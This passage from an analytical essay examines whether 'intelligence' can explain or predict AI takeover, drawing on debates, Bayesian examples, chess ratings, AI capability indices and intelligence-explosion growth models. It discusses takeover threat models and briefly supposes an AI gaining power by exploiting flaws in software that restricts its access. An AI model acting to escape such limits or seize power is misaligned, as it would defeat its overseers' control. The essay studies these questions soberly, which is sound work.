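Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who then wrote as Yvain, replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". If a cheetah won a race because it was fast, it did not win because it had a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" excludes larger numbers, better weapons and luck. Neither is the deepest explanation available. A biologist could describe the cheetah's muscles, and perhaps one day somebody will describe how a good general's brain works. But we often don't need the deepest explanation. A history of the First World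 War, for example, doesn't need to mention the electrons in the assassin's brain. Alexander considers an explanation mysterious only if it accounts for something by referring to something else on the same level.

Kruel answered that the point of his post was that nobody can estimate the probability or size of an AI's advantage from a word as vague as "intelligence". In the post, he had made the much broader claim that the word allows no new predictions at all. Alexander has the stronger argument about the broad claim, and Kruel about the narrow one.

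The comparison with speed is also imperfect, because anyone can time a cheetah before the race. One reader remarked that superior numbers are just as easy to count, but that he could think of no way to measure tactical ability except to pit generals against each other and see who wins. If that is the only measure, "he won because he was a good tactician" comes close to the dormitive virtue. It differs only because it implies something about battles he has not fought yet. Chess ratings, which are based only on past results, predict future results in the same way.

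Some words identify things by what they do, and people can use them to make predictions without knowing the mechanism. Another reader gave the example of iron ore, which people before modern chemistry could describe only as a kind of rock from which a certain process yields iron. "This is iron ore" did not explain where the iron came from, but a smelter who could recognise the rock knew what to expect from it. *Emergence Spirals*, a reply written 18 years after Yudkowsky's original essay, makes a similar point about eyes. More than twenty species are supposed to have evolved them independently, out of different components, and it is still useful to call them all eyes. If you know that an unfamiliar animal has eyes, you can expect it to notice you in daylight but not in total darkness.

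Alexander thought that intelligence carries over from one task to another. A dog would be a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and politician, and teaching it military theory wouldn't make it a better general. Humans are better at all of these, even though they can't have evolved a separate faculty for submarine warfare. He concluded that an AI far above the human level should outperform us for the same reason that we outperform dogs.

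Kruel rejected the comparison. He said that very intelligent people are not usually the most powerful, and that battles depend a great deal on raw force and luck. He added that human beings are "Turing complete", meaning that a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation a computer can. A machine might then be faster and less biased than we are, but not as far above us as we are above dogs. This last argument is weak because it ignores how much time the computation would take. Another participant imagined an AI that thinks a billion times faster than a person, so that one second of its thinking would take the person about 32 years.

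His other doubts are harder to dismiss. The step from dogs to humans shows that general capability matters over that range, but not how much more of it would help in a given task. In checkers, greater capability gives no advantage once both sides play perfectly. A reader who sympathised with Kruel wondered whether much of life might be like that, with a finite stock of good strategies that bright people have already half mastered. Chess, mathematics and war could each have a different point beyond which more intelligence stops helping, and the word "intelligence" doesn't indicate where those points are.

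### The general who won four battles

The same reader described a general who wins four seemingly even battles in a row and then explains at length that he must be a genius. Suppose that a skilled general always wins, while an ordinary one wins an even battle half of the time. The ordinary general's chance of winning all four is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, so the likelihood ratio in favour of skill is 16, or about 12 decibans. How much we should believe him depends on where we start:

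even odds: 1 × 16 = 16 to 1, so the probability of skill is 16/17 ≈ 94%

1 general in 100 is skilled: 1/99 × 16 = 16/99, so the probability is 16/115 ≈ 14%

A commenter who assumed even odds gave the answer as 93 per cent, probably by subtracting 1/16 from one. That gives the chance that an ordinary general would not have won all four battles, which is a different quantity but close to the right answer at even odds. At 1 in 100, the subtraction still gives about 94 per cent, while the right answer is 14.

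Suppose one general in a hundred is skilled and wins every battle, while the other 99 each have an even chance of winning. After four battles each, the skilled general and about six of the others have perfect records, so a general with a perfect record has about a 14 per cent chance of being skilled. If the skilled general wins only three battles in four on average, the likelihood ratio for a perfect record drops from 16 to about 5, and the chance that a general with such a record is skilled drops to 5 per cent.

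How we came to hear of him also matters. Suppose sixteen generals fight a knockout tournament. After four rounds, one of them is certain to have won four battles in a row, even if all sixteen are equally good. The tournament therefore gives no evidence that any of them is skilled, though if one is, it is most likely the winner. The reader who introduced the general saw the same trick in the investment industry, where companies start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the record of the survivors.

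People can also mistake an AI's luck for intelligence. Suppose a developer tries a system on a hundred hard problems, and the system has a 1 per cent chance of solving each by luck. The chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. If the developer announces only the success, "it solved the problem because it is intelligent" will sound convincing but explain very little. If the developer had named that problem beforehand, the chance of solving it by luck would have been only 1 per cent. Explanations after the fact have some value, but we have to account for unreported attempts, and there are fewer of these when a prediction is on record.

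Even a long winning streak might show only that the general is good at battles. One commenter suggested testing whether he is intelligent in a broader sense by looking at his grades at the West Point military academy and at how well he plays chess and war games. If he is no better than average at any of them, we can explain his victories by saying he is a good tactician, but calling him intelligent would go beyond the evidence.

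### Hanson's theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson had already attacked the assumption that intelligence is a single thing that someone could increase. *The Betterness Explosion* (Hanson, 2011) describes an imaginary person who discovers a grand unified theory of betterness and uses it to improve her health, her wealth, her work habits and the theory itself. After a few rounds, she is so much better at everything that she wins elections or raises armies and ends up ruling the world, and everyone else has to hope that she is nice.

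The story is silly because we have no reason to think such a theory exists. "Better" is a word for whatever we want, and Hanson thinks "intelligent" is a similar word, for having many useful mental abilities at once. Making something broadly smarter would mean improving a great many abilities, and there is generally no quick way to do that. He allows an exception for someone who has been drugged, since nearly all their mental abilities will improve together when the drug wears off, but that only removes a handicap. He does not call an intelligence explosion impossible, but he wants clearer signs that a powerful general theory exists before anyone takes the fear especially seriously.

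The obvious reply is that some abilities contribute to many others. Learning from examples is useful in medicine, law and war, whereas no comparable ability improves both tea and haircuts. Developments since 2011 partly support this reply. Developers trained large language models mainly to predict the next word of a text, and the same models became better at translation, programming and school mathematics. Hanson's essay gave little reason to expect so much improvement from one method. But developers needed enormous amounts of text and computing power, and years of work by many people, to achieve it. Hanson was arguing against the idea that a single machine could do so alone in days or weeks.

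Hanson had not changed his mind by 2023. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast with Richard Hanania, he argued for starting from a very low probability, given the history of the world. He pointed out that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. That is some evidence, but it is weaker evidence about software, which people can copy and speed up, unlike the human brains that do much of a firm's thinking.

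### Arguments from magical technology

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the comparison with magic more carefully than Kruel. As Inverse recounts, he starts from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, imagines showing a modern phone to Isaac Newton. Despite his great intelligence, Newton could not have explained the phone, so he would have had no idea of its limits. Brooks thinks we are in the same position with a distant artificial general intelligence. Once people imagine a technology without limits, they can answer every objection by saying that it will be clever enough, and the argument becomes a matter of faith.

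This is a good objection to anyone who answers that way. It is a weaker reason to say nothing at all, because people can know some of a machine's limits without knowing how it works. Newton could have predicted from his own laws of motion that the phone would not float up off the table without pushing against something. Similarly, we can expect even a very advanced AI to need energy, and to need observations before it can learn facts that don't follow from what it already knows. A forecaster who accepts such limits has partly answered Brooks. But these limits are very loose, and a great many stories about AI takeover are consistent with them.

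### Which quantity is supposed to grow?

The philosopher David Thorstad grants more than the other critics do but still finds the case too weak. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) breaks the hypothesis into three claims: that some quantity will grow, that its growth will accelerate, and that this will lead to a sharp break in human history. He takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents and accepts, for the sake of argument, that the concept makes sense. Most of the paper is about growth, including the tendency of research to get harder as it goes on, but he returns to the concept of general intelligence when the claims get very large.

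The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad says anyone who believes this must explain what sort of intelligence they mean, and why an increase in it should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI systems. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In every field, the amount of computation grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

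The choice of scale makes this evidence less clear than it seems. In the usual chess rating system, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten (counting a draw as half a win). If a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating grows linearly while its odds against that opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so believers and sceptics need to name the quantity they mean before they argue about how fast it grows.

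Thorstad finds a similar slip in Chalmers's argument for his proportionality thesis. Chalmers remarked that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But the thesis is about intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. One way to repair the argument is to refer throughout only to the ability to design AI systems. Yudkowsky's 2013 report partly does this by making its central quantity the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind you get by putting mental work into building minds. The repair narrows the conclusion, because an explosion in the ability to design AI systems gives you a superb designer of AI systems, and it takes a further argument to show that this designer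 would also be good at politics or chemistry.

Thorstad's sharpest criticism is of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known case for expecting rapid progress beyond the human level. Bostrom gives five reasons why AI might remain easy to improve. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but over-interpreted. For instance, an AI may well get better by reading the entire Library of Congress, but that is no reason to expect superintelligence, since humanity has long had the library. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight into software might be enough, and that an AI whose general reasoning becomes good enough could use it to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad argues that these hardly go beyond the claim they are meant to support. Saying that one quick step might be enough does little to explain why progress would suddenly be fast.

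He is right that this is not evidence, but it makes the claim easier to test. If a single insight is enough, we should see a large jump in ability without a matching increase in computing power or data, and if progress consists of many small steps, we should not.

When Harris summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would convince Thorstad. Thorstad partly answers this in the paper by inviting opponents to produce a plausible measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. Another commenter proposed defining the singularity without reference to intelligence, as the economy growing more than tenfold within a decade, which is about 26 per cent a year. That would at least be easy to check, though a world could meet the definition without any AI being able to take control of it.

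### Speaking of power instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a more thorough change of vocabulary, which separates capability from power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is how much it can change in the world. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" is no longer a coherent idea once we make this distinction.

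An example from the discussion of Kruel's post fits their view well. An ordinary modern person who tried to take over ancient Rome would rely on technology and foreknowledge, not on being cleverer than the Romans. The distinction also matters in practice, because people can limit a system's power without making it less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor list monitoring, fail-safes and the rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its job needs.

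Critics reply that somebody has to invent the tools and decide how to use them, and so far people have always done both. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what will be left for brain power once machines replace that too. A capable enough system might also gain power that nobody gave it, for instance by finding a flaw in the software that restricts its access. So capability is different from power but can lead to it, and people can investigate how easily that happens.

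"Power" also works less well than "intelligence" as an explanation. Taking over the world means gaining a great deal of power, so "the AI will take over because it is more powerful" nearly restates the outcome. By Alexander's standard, that makes the explanation mysterious. The word is more useful for describing what we fear, with capability as one possible cause.

### Filling in what the word leaves out

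Someone who says "because it is more intelligent" can make the claim testable by saying which rival explanations it excludes, which tasks it covers and how large the advantage is. In the case of the AI that invents nanotechnology, a believer might say that an AI with the same laboratory, budget and data as a human team will be better at designing molecules that fold into a chosen shape. That excludes money, equipment and secret information as explanations. She might expect each of the AI's designs to have an 80 per cent chance of working, compared with 20 per cent for the human team's. A sceptic would expect 20 per cent for both.

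Each design that works now multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each failure divides them by 4. If eight of the AI's ten designs work, the odds in her favour rise by a factor of 4⁶, or about 4,000. If only five work, the odds don't change, because five is midway between the two forecasts, even though the AI has probably done better than the human team.

Even if the AI clearly succeeded at designing molecules, we would learn little about whether it could persuade a parliament or run a factory. To predict that, she would need figures for those tasks, or evidence that systems that design good molecules tend to do well at them too. To add "within weeks", she would also have to say how long each design takes to make and test.

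## Can an outcome be predicted when the steps cannot?

When critics ask how an AI could take over the world, believers often answer that they can predict the result without knowing the method. Their argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best one he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player might therefore seem to predict nothing.

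Yudkowsky replies that the belief is about the game's final position, which he expects to be a win for Kasparov rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G. A vast number of positions fit that prediction, but it could still be proved wrong by a vast number of others. The more probability he puts on a win for Kasparov, the better a player he thinks Kasparov is.

His other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if your friend lived in another part of town. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the way. An outcome prediction forecasts where a process will end without forecasting its steps.

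### Thermostats and pinballs

A commenter named Richard thought it unremarkable that an outcome can be predicted when the steps cannot. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. We can predict the result because the system adjusts its actions to produce it. Richard added that we can recognise such a system from the outside, since the result stays the same while the actions vary. Outcome prediction is therefore sound in principle, and it doesn't require intelligence. But the prediction fails if the heater is too small to keep the room warm, for example when someone opens all the windows in a blizzard.

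Another reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although no intelligence guides it. We can tell the cases apart by making the outcome harder to reach. A driver who finds a road closed will take another road, but a pinball won't climb to a hole raised above the table.

If we know the probability of each bounce, we can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but we can't work out that Kasparov will win from the probabilities of his individual moves. In a companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to Kasparov's moves. He would then have the same expectations about the machine's next move as about Kasparov's, but the machine would play far worse.

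Suppose a game has five critical moments. At each one, three moves look equally good to Yudkowsky, so he gives each a probability of 1/3, but two of them lose. If Kasparov always finds the right move, he survives all five moments, while the machine has a (1/3)⁵ chance of surviving them, or about 0.4 per cent. Yudkowsky's probabilities for single moves do not include his belief that Kasparov will choose the right move, whichever it is.

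Unpredictable moves alone are not evidence of skill. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that you can't predict the moves of an opponent who plays at random, but you can confidently predict that you will win. So we can't infer who would win from our inability to foresee what a superintelligent AI would do. We need separate grounds for thinking that the AI is good at the task.

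### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players get those grounds from past results. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
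| 800 | 0.99 |

Someone who thinks the players are equally good expects a score of 0.50, so the two beliefs predict different scores, though one game may provide little evidence for either. Suppose the true lead is 200 points, and ignore draws. Each win for the stronger player favours the 200-point hypothesis over equality by a factor of 0.76/0.50, or 1.8 decibans, and each loss counts 3.2 decibans against it. The average gain is about 0.6 decibans per game, so it takes about twenty games to collect 12 decibans, the same amount of evidence as the general's four victories.

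The formula contains no information about chess itself. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual score and the expected one. With a constant of 10, which is usual for top players, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains 2.4 points for a win. The rating summarizes the player's past results, and predicting from it means assuming that future games will be like past ones.

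Past results sometimes fail to predict an outcome. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers and beat them all, which was not much of a surprise, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). In 1997 he lost to IBM's Deep Blue by 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess. Extrapolating from his 1985 record would have given the wrong winner, because that record was against much weaker computers. He later told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, that top players no longer play machines "because you know the outcome."

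### When the argument works

Predicting a skilled player's result requires knowing the player's goal and record on similar tasks. Skill must also decide the result in that domain, and the opponent must not have an advantage large enough to offset it. The 1997 match shows that an outdated record can lead to a wrong prediction.

If Kasparov is trying to let a child win, his skill makes the child's victory more certain. Knowing the goal also helps us rule out some actions. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. We can be confident of this because the program has no arm and its designers gave it no task outside the game. We could rule out much less if a system had wider access and a goal that nobody had checked.

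Predicting an outcome from skill also requires that skill still makes a difference, which it no longer does in checkers (draughts) once both sides play perfectly. In chaotic systems, a far more capable forecaster would still do better, but each further gain would take much more effort. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately then allows for about ten more doublings, which extends the useful forecast by about twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty days.

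Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits are real but doubts that people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament on political events, the best participants, most of whom had no special expertise in the subjects, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Human performance on these questions evidently had room to improve, but this doesn't show how much more accurate than the best forecasters it is possible to be.

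Many activities lie between chess and coin tossing. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which good moves still reliably improve the chance of success. In such activities, the same skill can support a nearly certain prediction about a long series but only a very weak one about a single event. A player who wins 55 per cent of rounds has an 84 per cent chance of being ahead after 101 rounds, and a chance of over 99.9 per cent after 1,001.

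### How much material makes up for skill

Chess also lets us measure how large an advantage the weaker side needs to offset the stronger side's skill. In an odds game, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how the developers of Leela, an open-source chess program, trained a neural network specifically for these games.

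On 29 November 2025, strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem played slow games against the program Leela, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it played at blitz speed, using far less time than its opponents. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 155 rating points under the Elo formula. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so Leela played like someone rated about 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master (the title below International Master and grandmaster). In every game a human won, that player scored at least 97 per cent on the website's measure of accuracy.

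In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, people need a much larger material advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up only a knight. The organiser offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to win a series of 30 games. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games or so, at three minutes a side. The organiser then added one second per move. After more than 400 further games, the only player to have won a series was the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, who lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14.

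| What Leela gives up | Speed | Where humans start to win |
|---|---|---|
| Two knights | Slow | Around 2000, a strong club player |
| A rook | Slow | Around 2400, an International Master |
| A knight | Slow | Around 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| A queen | Blitz | Close to International Master level |
| A queen for a knight | Blitz | Strong grandmasters only |
| A rook | Blitz | Above most of the world's top 50, against whom Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |

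These are mainly estimates by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers. Some rest on little evidence. The Jerusalem event included only two games at knight odds, both of which Leela won, and Kaufman thinks the young players there were probably better than their ratings. Still, skill can clearly make up for a surprising amount of material, though less when the weaker player has time to think. At rook odds, Kaufman puts the difference between blitz and slow chess at about 600 rating points. If the odds are large enough, the stronger player cannot win, since a player with only a king can never give checkmate.

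Leela's success also depends on the kind of opponent. A participant in the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) says the program chooses the trickiest move instead of the strongest and avoids exchanging pieces, which works well against people but probably less so against other programs. Its exact aim matters too. It plays as if its opponent were good enough to score half the points, so if it is still behind, it often accepts a draw by repetition. This gave weaker players in Jerusalem some easy draws. Someone who knew only that Leela tries to win would have been too confident that it would beat them.

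### A rating for AI systems

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the nearest thing to an Elo rating for general-purpose AI systems. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of benchmarks at 41. Developers don't test every system on every benchmark, and a benchmark that was hard in 2023 may be useless today because every new system scores close to 100 per cent. The index therefore has to compare systems that were tested on different benchmarks, using other systems that were tested on both benchmarks.

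Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that every benchmark has its own slope. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the table of known scores. The calculation uses no other data, such as a system's release date or how much compute its developer used.

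Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08:

capability 140: 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, 39 per cent on WeirdML

capability 150: 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, 59 per cent on WeirdML

Like the Celsius scale, the index has an arbitrary zero point and unit. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. It is therefore meaningless to call one score twice another, but differences between scores are meaningful. On ARC-AGI, for example, ten more points multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^2.1, or about 8.

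The estimate becomes less precise when a system is too good for the test. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using a simplified version of the index, in which one score determines a model's capability to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95 per cent leaves an uncertainty of 4 points.

### One ability or many

A single number is useful only if systems that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

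In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight. The equivalent sum for a battery of human intelligence tests captures a similar share of the variation between people.

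The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tasks such as computer use and office work, and negative weight to visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five highest models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". It seems to reflect what one company chose to work on more than a natural division of intelligence.

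Other researchers have found different structures. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study in 2023 found three factors in language models and another found only one, and argues that neither used a wide enough range of tests to settle the question. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested far more models, over 4,000 from a public leaderboard, though many were variants of the same few originals. They compared six possible structures by how well each predicted held-back answers. Each structure's score is the chance that it gave a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50.

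| Structure | Held-back answers | Error in fitting the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| A general factor plus one for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A single general factor predicts a model's answers well by itself, but the model's record on the same benchmark predicts them better. The general factor is needed mainly to explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Hardy and colleagues also found that making models larger does not improve results everywhere, and that progress on one benchmark can coincide with worse results on another.

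Comparing AI systems with people makes the unevenness much more obvious. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. On the hardest part of GPQA, skilled generalists scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scored about 95 per cent. A single scale of ability can't represent both results, because it would have to rank people both above and below the same models.

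The lab therefore fitted four abilities instead of one, which predicted left-out scores much better. At the end of August 2026, this version placed the best models above every group of humans in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and probably above the average person but below experts on abstract puzzles. But only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently.

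None of these checks used a wholly unfamiliar kind of task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, comes closest by comparing the combined capability score with time horizons. A model's time horizon, as estimated by the research organisation METR, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to a reader's summary of the paper, the combined score predicted time horizons better than single benchmarks did, which typically explained 62 per cent of the variation. That is encouraging, but METR's tasks are mostly in software, which several of the benchmarks also cover.

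### Why do the scores rise together?

In a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, the tall ones read better. Nobody concludes that height helps with reading, because both increase with age. Benchmark scores could be related in the same way. Suppose that a model's score in mathematics is the general progress up to its release date plus an unrelated quirk, and that its score in programming is the same progress plus another quirk. If progress varies three times as much as each quirk (measured by variance), the correlation is

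3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

which is close to the 0.73 that Epoch AI found. Yet in this example, ability in mathematics does nothing for programming, and models released on the same day would show no correlation at all. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability lies behind performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. Heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence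 for it. But early language models, trained on ordinary text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks, as we would expect in the deep world.

A good test would use a task that none of the systems had been trained for. In the deep world, the general score would still rank the systems correctly, while in the contingent world it would do little better than chance. Epoch AI suggests such a test but says it would be hard to run because outsiders don't know what the systems were trained on.

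### From measured tasks to unmeasured ones

Even in the deep world, the index can't predict whether an AI system will succeed at a new task. The formula needs the task's difficulty and slope, which come from the scores of systems that have already attempted it. It's like trying to predict a chess game from Kasparov's rating without knowing his opponent's. If the slope were 0.1, a system at 160 would succeed 73 per cent of the time at a task of difficulty 150, but only 5 per cent of the time at one of difficulty 190.

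At the same slope, a system at 180 on the index has about seven times the odds of success of one at 160, whatever the difficulty. So if directing research depends on general capability, we can expect later systems to be better at it than earlier ones, but we can't infer when they will be better than people.

High scores on science tests don't establish that AI models can do research well. On a set of chemistry questions that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used, the best model scored 81 per cent, while people with doctorates in the field scored 43 per cent. The lab thinks this reflects the models' recall across a whole field more than their ability to do science. Chemists can look up facts, but they need a different skill to choose which experiment to run.

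To test how well AI systems direct research, someone could give them and human researchers the same budgets and goals, then have judges compare the results without knowing who led each project. A few dozen short projects would start a track record, but projects that take years would build one much more slowly. Sotala's review of research on expertise suggests that people need prompt, clear feedback to become experts. AI systems may need it too, though they could work on many projects at once.

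Winning a conflict against humanity is much further from anything anyone has measured. No AI system has a track record in such a conflict, and a single attempt would leave more to chance than a long series. Leela shows that superior skill can overcome a large disadvantage, but under conditions a real conflict might not have. Its opponents could see the whole board, they had agreed to play, and nobody could change the rules. Leela's odds programs had also played more than a million games by December 2025. To apply this result to a conflict, a forecaster would have to estimate how much the human side's money, weapons and control of electricity are worth against the AI's skill, and how much time people would have to think.

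## What does an intelligence explosion predict when it is written as an equation?

In 2010, David Chalmers set out Good's argument in steps. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument goes, roughly:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
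3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers added that each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The third step depends on his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the ability to design the next system. If the thesis is true and people build a machine 10 per cent more capable than they are, that machine can design one 10 per cent more capable than itself. If this continues, the eighth machine will be more than twice as capable as people.

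The thesis is a claim about a rate of return, meaning how much each improvement in the present designer improves the next one. Like Good's argument, it leaves out how long a generation takes, so "soon afterwards" doesn't follow from it. For progress to speed up, the generations must get shorter or the gains must get bigger. This could happen if better software allowed the same computers to run more AI researchers.

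### From research papers to a growth equation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles.

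If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and the work keeps growing by half each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the doublings speed up if the work needed for each one grows more slowly than the workforce. The break-even point is where both double each time.

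Economists use a more general equation for technological progress. Let S be software efficiency and L the amount of research labour. In the simplest version,

growth rate of S = a × L / S^(1/r)

where a is a constant. Dividing by S^(1/r) represents ideas getting harder to find as software improves. The number r is the returns to research, or how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With r = 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

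As long as people do the research, L depends on how many of them developers hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to S, because twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of L, and b for the new constant, gives:

growth rate of S = b × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. We can also express this in doubling times. From one doubling to the next, the effort needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) and the workforce by a factor of 2, so

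next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The slowing toy model corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the accelerating one to about 1.7.

### What an observer would see

Suppose the first doubling after AI systems take over the research lasts 100 days.

| r | Change per doubling | First five doublings, in days | Efficiency gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 0.71 | 100, 71, 50, 35, 25 | Infinite after 341 days |
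| 1.2 | × 0.89 | 100, 89, 79, 71, 63 | 21-fold |
| 1 | × 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 13-fold |
| 0.8 | × 1.19 | 100, 119, 141, 168, 200 | 8-fold |

With r at 2, doubling times would halve with every two doublings, so anyone who kept records would notice within months. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take about a tenth less time than the last. With r at 0.8, progress would be fast at first but gradually slow, and the fifth doubling would take twice as long as the first.

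Rapid progress just after automation is therefore poor evidence for an explosion, because it would happen in all four cases. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Only a comparison of later doublings with earlier ones can give strong evidence for an r of 1.2 over an r of 0.8, or the reverse.

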